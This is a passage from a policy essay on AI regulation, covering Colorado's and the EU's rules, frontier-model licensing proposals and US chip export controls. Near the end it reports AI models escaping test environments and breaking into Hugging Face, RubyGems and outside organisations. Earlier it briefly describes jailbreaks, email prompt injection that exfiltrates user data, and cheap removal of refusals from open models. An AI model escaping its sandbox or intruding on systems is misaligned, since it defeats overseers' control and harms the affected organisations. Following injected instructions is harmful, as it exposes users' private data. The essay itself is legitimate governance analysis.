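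The city could fix much of this and still regulate uses. It could require every employer with a hiring tool to register it, set a minimum ratio, or investigate without waiting for complaints. But Local Law 144 does point to a lasting difficulty with laws triggered by use. Regulators can usually tell when a company has released a model, but uses take place inside thousands of separate businesses, and each has some freedom to describe its use in a way that avoids the law.

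### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk scheme. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact.

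Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" because he thought it was complex and would add to a patchwork of state laws. The legislature tried and failed to rewrite it, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027.

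Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general when they discover discrimination. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) points out that the law's definitions use the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" and "artificial intelligence".

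The statute that replaced Colorado's 2024 AI Act keeps the division between developers and deployers and most of the list of covered decisions. Developers must still give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses and known limitations. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool and, if it materially influences a rejection, explain its role within 30 days. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The 2024 act offered a similar appeal. Under the new statute, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and cannot simply defer to the software, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

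The new law is broader in some respects. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it removes exemptions for banks and probably applies to tools with less influence on the decision. In a discrimination suit, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Goodwin expects this liability to encourage companies to test their tools, even though the law no longer requires it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* is more critical because many likely users of these tools remain exempt and individuals cannot sue under the law itself.

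Goodwin may be right about large vendors with cautious lawyers. But liability only motivates a company that expects to be sued, and an applicant who sees only her own rejection has little evidence of bias. Much like the GDPR, the new law gives her better information about her own case and a way to have it reviewed, but it drops the requirement that someone examine the results for all applicants.

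The bill's sponsors described it as a balance between protecting consumers and not overburdening businesses. Polis said replacing the old law would "boost Colorado innovation", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Colorado also faced outside pressure. A presidential order of December 2025 criticised the state's existing act by name, and in April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's views into their products. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and the state agreed to suspend enforcement.

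An analysis on LexBlog attributes the content of the new law to local business pressure and the governor's working group, and credits the federal government mainly with speeding it up. The dates support this, since Polis was asking for changes in May 2024, 19 months before the presidential order. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) also reports that legislators adopted the working group's proposal almost word for word. The repeal is therefore good evidence that businesses found the duties expensive or feared they would be. But no company ever had to complete an impact assessment under the act, so the repeal provides no evidence about whether these assessments reduce discrimination.

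The argument has since moved to the detailed rules. Colorado's attorney general published a draft in October 2026 and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least another twelve months. Consumer groups complained that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility.

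California's rules on automated decisions will start to apply on the same day as Colorado's law, but they are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. If a recruiter understands the software's ranking of candidates, weighs it with other information and has the power to reject it, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's law still could. A California employer can therefore avoid the rules by having a competent person make the decision. This may be a good result if that person really makes the decision and does not routinely approve the top-ranked candidate.

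### The EU's delay

The EU kept its high-risk scheme but postponed it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in already regulated products to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes technical standards as a major difficulty that contributed to the delay. The standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so companies would have had to meet broad legal requirements without an agreed way to test compliance. The Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, also presented it as part of a wider effort to reduce the cost of EU rules for business.

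The duties on general-purpose models remain in force, and none of the eight changes that Orrick lists postpones them. They apply to far fewer companies than the high-risk duties do, and developers have had an official code of practice to follow since July 2025. The high-risk duties affect makers of hiring, exam-marking and credit-scoring software, among many others, and each needs to know what counts as accurate or fair in its own field.

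The delay shows a weakness in the design of the rules. The Commission wrote a single set of general duties for very different uses and relied on standards bodies to turn them into requirements that engineers could test. That took longer than legislators expected, though they could have foreseen it. The lack of a standard is not evidence of whether a vendor that follows one will produce a fairer hiring tool, and nobody will be able to study that in Europe until the duties apply.

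Even then, many tools will be exempt. An Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. A vendor could sell its ranking program in November 2027, change little, and avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid large improvements afterward. For applicants, this exemption may matter more than the 16-month delay.

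The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Advertising an image generator for another purpose does not exempt its provider. According to Orrick, the bans also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. The bans therefore regulate what providers build into their systems as well as harmful uses.

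### The present case for regulating uses

Supporters of use-based regulation argue that the same language model can summarise a novel or help to decide who gets a mortgage, and only the second use needs much supervision. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm a16z, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. The paper adds that rules on how engineers build models would burden small developers without making a fraudster any more liable for fraud. a16z invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules on developers, but that does not refute its argument.

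An essay in Fortune (2026) also raises a practical objection to approving models before release, arguing that a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, every setting and every tool the model might use, including tools not yet invented. The essay recommends continuous evaluation of how AI systems behave in the real world. It seems right about the limits of testing, but those limits are a reason to test after release as well as before it. Crash tests cannot reproduce every accident either, but they are still useful.

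*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) focuses more on power. It argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so the only way to prevent all misuse of a general-purpose model is to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service instead. Those with full access would then have a large advantage over everyone else. This is a strong objection to a law that requires proof of safety in every possible use, but a much weaker one to a law that requires developers to take reasonable precautions.

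Regulating uses works best for the biased hiring tool, because the harm depends on the setting and the employer and vendor are easy to identify. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development, but even they do not extend their case for regulating large developers to narrow systems built for specific tasks. Rules on uses have a poor record in New York and Colorado, but a compute threshold would have helped the job applicant even less.

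The attack on the hospital is much harder for use-based rules to address. The attacker will not register as a deployer or carry out an impact assessment, and the hospital may not be using AI at all. Annex III covers AI that helps run critical infrastructure safely, not a chatbot that a criminal uses to attack it. A supporter of use-based rules could reply that governments should make hospitals secure their networks, which would help against attackers with any kind of tool. But many hospitals have old equipment and little money for security, and a developer might have been able to deny the attacker the chatbot's help.

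The comparison a16z makes with a hammer fails here because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives the attacker's requests and produces the answers. It therefore has a chance to notice and stop, whereas a hammer manufacturer doesn't know what its customer is doing. Legislators could copy the EU's new bans and prohibit systems that readily help with cyberattacks because they lack reasonable safeguards. They might call this a rule about use, but the developer would have to comply with it, mostly by testing and changing its model.

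## General-purpose models and the case for regulating the model, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. This doesn't suit large language models, because the same model can mark exams, write advertisements and fix computer code. Annex III did not list these models, so the proposal gave their developers almost no duties. A recital asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate with their customers as appropriate.

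Suppose a small company builds an exam-marking tool on another company's model. Under the proposal, the small company is the provider of a high-risk system and has to check that the training data represent the pupils whose work the tool will mark. But it uses the model over the internet and has never seen the data. If it discovers that the tool underrates pupils who write in a regional dialect, it can reword its instructions or switch suppliers, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer may also replace the model with a version that has different faults. If hundreds of other companies used the same model, each would have to find and work around its faults separately.

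In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate along with the appliances that run on it. Hadfield also points out that outside researchers can buy a car and take it apart but cannot reproduce the largest models or their training. The electricity comparison is a good argument for fixing shared faults in the model itself. It is less helpful for deciding what the rules should require, because engineers know what voltage is safe but nobody has an equivalent figure for a language model.

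### How the EU text changed

Slovenia chaired the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in the second half of 2021. In November it proposed a draft with a new Article 52a. Under that article, supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring anyone under the Act, and whoever put the system to a regulated use would become the provider. This made the law clearer, but the exam-marking company would still have the same duties, which it could not meet.

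France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed moving some duties to the developer. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, which it would have had up to 18 months to do after the Act entered into force. A developer could avoid these duties by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and acted on any misuse it learned about. Many developers would presumably have done this, because it took only a sentence in the terms of use. The duties also still depended on the uses listed in Annex III, so a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network did not affect whether they applied.

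OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Hadfield says ChatGPT caused major last-minute revisions to the Act. That is a fair description of what followed, but governments had already been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. Its Article 28b applied to "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. Making such a model available, even as open source, would now have triggered the duties, however it was later used. Before doing so, the developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing the model, write instructions for companies building on it, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would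 have had further duties, such as summarising the copyrighted material they had trained on. The article set no minimum size or capability, so a university releasing a small language model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI releasing its most capable one.

Negotiators then discussed stricter rules for the most capable models only, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules on foundation models. They made a serious argument that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and how the developer tested it. There would be no penalties at first, so the self-regulation would have been mandatory only in name. Two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph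 Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules on models, and their governments did not want to handicap them against American rivals.

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to provide documentation and respect copyright. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, would also have to test for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The deal included the codes the three governments wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties, and developers that broke those duties could be fined.

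### The duties, the Code and the guidelines

Article 53 of the final Act sets out the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and share it on request with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish the summary of its training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. This information helps the exam-marking company choose a model and argue with its supplier, but the company still cannot fix the model it already uses.

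Providers of open-source models do not have to produce either set of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses this exemption if it charges for commercial use, and usually if it collects personal data in return for access.

Article 55 adds four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. The provider does not need the Commission's permission to release the model, but Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list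 of these models.

"Assess and reduce systemic risks" is a vague requirement, so the Act invites developers to follow a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept, tests the model against those levels, and sends the AI Office a report before release. It must report the most urgent incidents within two days.

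About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral also signed, less than two years after lobbying against binding rules. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

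The Code leaves much of the detail to developers, and there is a case for this. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators start with broad principles and move towards specific rules as they learn more, because they think safety practices are immature and developers currently understand them better than officials do. But their approach also requires regulators to watch closely how developers apply the principles, because developers' incentives differ from the public's. A few days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, which is few for checking the work of several of the richest companies in the world.

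The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle some of the Act's definitions. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also explain the one-third rule for people who modify a model. The test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute used for the change, as a share of the original training compute, is only the usual sign of that. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that if the modifier does not know the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

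If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the Commission will normally treat a company that adapts it as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than 10^25 operations, which hardly any will. This threshold is sensible for a hospital that teaches a model its own terminology, and it spares thousands of small companies from paperwork. But someone can remove the refusals from an openly published model with a tiny fraction of that compute. The result may be much more dangerous than the original, and the person who made it will probably have no duties under these rules.

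### The argument from unexpected abilities, failed safeguards and rapid spread

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case for regulating the model. It appeared in July 2023, between Parliament's vote and the final deal, and argued that rules for particular sectors would leave some of the most severe risks untouched. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though according to the paper, being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

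Anderljung and colleagues begin by arguing that it is hard to know what a model can do. As developers use more compute and data, a model's average error tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Their examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or result from how people measure them. Their conclusion does not depend much on who is right, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and a developer may miss a dangerous skill even if it developed gradually.

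Models also improve after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at many problems, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do more than the model alone. A developer that tests the bare model before release may therefore underestimate what customers will be able to do with it a few months later.

The paper also warns that safeguards fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker the user's private data. Many harmful requests look harmless out of context, since a propagandist may ask for the same kind of persuasive text as an advertiser.

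Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A month later, a Stanford team spent less than $600 training a version of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using outputs from an OpenAI model. Later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original, so the Stanford project is weaker evidence of spread than it first appeared. A thief could also take a model before its developer releases it, and rules that apply only from release would then come too late.

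These problems reinforce one another. If a developer publishes a model and someone later discovers that it can help design a weapon, the developer can't recall the copies. The paper therefore recommended that developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether to release it, and repeat the assessment when new information emerged. Articles 53 and 55 require most of these steps in some form. There is no evidence that the paper caused the EU to adopt them, and Parliament had voted for similar duties three weeks before the paper appeared.

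The definition was the weakest part of the argument. The paper defined frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but acknowledged that this was too imprecise for a statute. It suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute.

### Licences, approval and registration

Anderljung and colleagues also discussed licences, which go further than anything in the EU Act. A developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug, and might need another to develop one at all. They pointed to American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which cover research because test flights can kill people and pathogens can leak from laboratories. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that requiring them for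 the models of 2023 could be excessive.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licensing at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body. A 2026 Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

The most detailed version, in *Certified Safe* (2024), is based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would apply for authorisation, giving a timetable, its security measures and an estimate of how the model's capabilities would grow. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could deploy it and which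 safety measures had to continue afterwards.

*Certified Safe* begins its argument with a liquid medicine for strep throat, which an American company sold in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The report also notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year.

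These are good examples of approval working, but both products have a known purpose. A regulator approves a drug for a particular illness, at a particular dose, and an aircraft has to fly without crashing. Nobody can write an equally complete list of requirements for a model whose uses are unknown, and Annex III failed for the same reason. *Certified Safe* includes both the list of requirements and the experiments to test them among its five main challenges. Another is that a developer might secretly use an uncertified model inside the company. A regulator could still approve a model on narrower grounds, such as that it gives little help with biological weapons and is hard to steal. That approval would have some value, but it would be misleading to call the model "certified safe".

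A registry would require much less of developers. In July 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country, starting with models just larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but the model would not have to pass a test. Hadfield chose the threshold to mark where governments no longer understood the technology, and did not claim that danger began there.

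Unusually, commercial buyers would have to check the registration, as employers in many countries must check that a new employee is allowed to work. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the government could suspend its registration, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using it. A suspension could work quickly against a hosted model, including a foreign one, but criminals with a downloaded copy would ignore it. Developers would not need to register models they never deployed.

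### Whether safety is a property of the model

All these schemes assume that a regulator can learn something useful about a model's safety by examining it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this in *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A phishing email, for example, tricks the recipient into giving away a password. A model has no way to distinguish a bank's request for a convincing customer service message from a fraudster's. The harm comes from the link that someone adds afterwards and the people who receive the message, and an email provider can see both. On this view, defenders should spend more effort on spam filters and secure networks, and assume that attackers will have capable models whatever the law requires.

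This argument is right about phishing, and it is a strong reason not to expect a model to recognise every bad intention. It works less well where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to causing harm. Instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, for example, are dangerous in most hands. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is a safeguard in the model, while limiting what a chatbot can do with a customer's bank account is a safeguard in the product or setting.

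A law that applies to models can also require measures outside them. Article 55 requires the provider to reduce risks, and this duty covers whatever the provider controls, so it can block suspicious accounts or monitor for attacks as well as retrain the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore weakens the case for requiring a model to pass a fixed safety test more than the case for requiring its developer to take reasonable care.

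Openly published models are harder to regulate because the developer can't block accounts or monitor use once people run their own copies. A strict duty to control risk could therefore amount to a ban on openly publishing the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that open release usually benefits the public, for example by letting academics examine models they could not afford to train, but thought developers might need to withhold the most dangerous capabilities until they could release them safely. Critics reply that withholding them leaves the best models with a few large companies.

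The cost of compliance can also favour those companies, because a large developer can spread the salaries of a compliance team over billions of dollars of revenue and a start-up cannot. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Suspicion is reasonable when employees of the leading companies help to write a proposal that would make entering their market harder. But exempting the model's developer also burdens small companies, because the duties then fall on the exam-marking start-up. The EU's compromise, with light duties for most models and heavy ones for a few, probably limits both problems, though it does little for a new company trying to train one of the most capable models.

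### The hospital attack and the internal model

If a criminal uses a chatbot to shut down a hospital's network, the EU's model rules cover more of the case than its list of high-risk uses does. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer must have considered cyberattacks before releasing it. Under the Code, the developer must also have tested how much the model helps attackers and added safeguards if the risk was too high. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the developer may have to report an attack far smaller than one that would count as a catastrophe in California. The safeguards might still fail to stop the attacker, and the developer largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. An attacker who chooses a smaller model, or an open one with its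 refusals removed, may avoid the safeguards altogether.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own research. Article 2 applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and excludes research, testing and development before that point. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites a recital under which the duties apply once a model is on the market, but also gives reasons why internal models might still be covered, including a broader reading of "placing on the market". The recital offers some support for covering them, because it exempts a developer's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its public chatbot might not qualify for that exemption.

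The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. This broad reading is easy to defend for a model that the developer eventually releases, but much harder for one that never leaves the company. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, so a developer that ignored them throughout training would be in breach by the time it released the model.

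This became a practical question in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model got into three outside organisations during testing. Both incidents affected real organisations but happened during tests, which Article 2 appears to exclude. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

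The AI Office gained those powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. At the time, the Commission could not yet fine OpenAI for this.

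OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

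If the courts accept that theory, the Act would have considerable influence over unreleased models, but its strongest remedies are poorly suited to them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, but it cannot recall a model that the developer never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also warned, in Soares's article, that a provider can say it has shut down the model concerned and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they can require, perhaps including limits on models' internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

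Legislators could remove most of the doubt by making training the trigger for regulation, as a development licence would. The regulator would then need a way to learn that a company had started a large training run, even if the company did not disclose it.

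## Controls on chips and cloud computing, from 2022

A developer can hide its plans for a training run more easily than it can hide the equipment. The largest runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government that cannot observe a developer's work may still be able to find out who bought the chips, or block the sale.

California and the EU use the number of operations that went into training a model to decide which developers have duties. US export controls apply to the hardware itself, so a company may need a licence to ship a chip whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The export controls are much stricter, since a Chinese company does not get the chips if its supplier is refused a licence, while a developer above California's threshold has to write reports.

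### The argument for controlling hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that make them easier to control. Large AI projects need so many chips and so much power that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to particular buyers. Officials can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. Very few companies can make them.

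The supply chain for AI chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the goods on the international control list for nuclear suppliers each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

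Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use this control to learn who can train large models, direct chips towards beneficial projects, or deny them to companies that break the rules. They also list several weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given result, and some dangerous specialised models need little to begin with. Buyers who cannot get chips legally have a reason to smuggle them or develop their own. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and whoever controls the chips gains a lot of power. The paper therefore recommends excluding small-scale computing from the controls.

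### The 2022 limits and the A800

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first major rule on AI chips in October 2022. American law already restricted exports that the seller knew would help a weapons programme. But the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that China had deliberately blurred the boundary between its civilian and military industries, which made it hard to tell what a buyer would do with a chip. The bureau therefore required a licence to export any chip above a certain performance to any buyer in China, and presumed that it would refuse most applications. The rule was deliberately over-inclusive, so a Chinese hospital that wanted the chips to read scans would face the same presumption of refusal as a missile laboratory.

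A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it was working on. Counting bits makes chips easier to compare, because the same chip can usually perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second when exchanging data with other chips, as ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out.

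Nvidia's A100, then one of the most popular chips for training AI, could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both criteria for requiring a licence. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially the same chip with the same score, but needed no licence because its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

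The bureau's test included link speed because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, and slow links leave some chips waiting. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The A800 was worse for training, though not by nearly enough to achieve what the bureau wanted.

### How the 2023 formula closed the gap

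In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. The bureau kept the performance threshold of 4,800 but renamed the measure "total processing performance", or TPP. The A800 scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence.

Without a limit on link speed, a Chinese company might have bought many smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and connected them. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres. Under the strictest tier, a chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law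 firm Wiley.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the manufacturer cuts the design in half, each new chip has a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres, so its density is still 6 and it still needs a licence. To avoid the rule, the manufacturer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which is expensive.

A lower tier covers weaker chips that are still useful for training. Export Compliance Daily gives this tier's limits as either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just outside both tiers. The table applies both tiers' limits to four Nvidia chips, with rounded figures.

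| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which is very important for running a trained model. Neither formula measured memory speed, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it said it would grant one. Manufacturers can work out from a published formula exactly what they may sell, so they will design chips that score just below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security can keep revising the formula, but each revision takes time. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, the bureau's *Implementation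 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Those buyers had a similar opportunity during the year the A800 stayed legal.

The 2023 rule also covered chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) explains that the bureau wanted to stop these companies from setting up data centres abroad to train their models. But they could still rent chips in other companies' data centres.

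### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau extended its controls worldwide through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule let 18 close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely and kept countries under US arms embargoes, including China, largely cut off. Most other countries could each import up to about 790 million TPP of computing power in total through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200. A company that met security requirements could apply for its own allowance, which did not count against its host country's, according to the bureau's guidance.

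The rule also controlled some models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new licence requirement for the parameters of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose parameters have not been published. The requirement started at 10^26 training operations, a threshold that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes as adjustable. A developer would have needed a licence to copy such a model to a server in many countries, but not to publish it online. This exemption has some logic, because a control on secret files mainly guards against their transfer to a rival, but the rule gave no protection against a dangerous model that its developer chose to publish.

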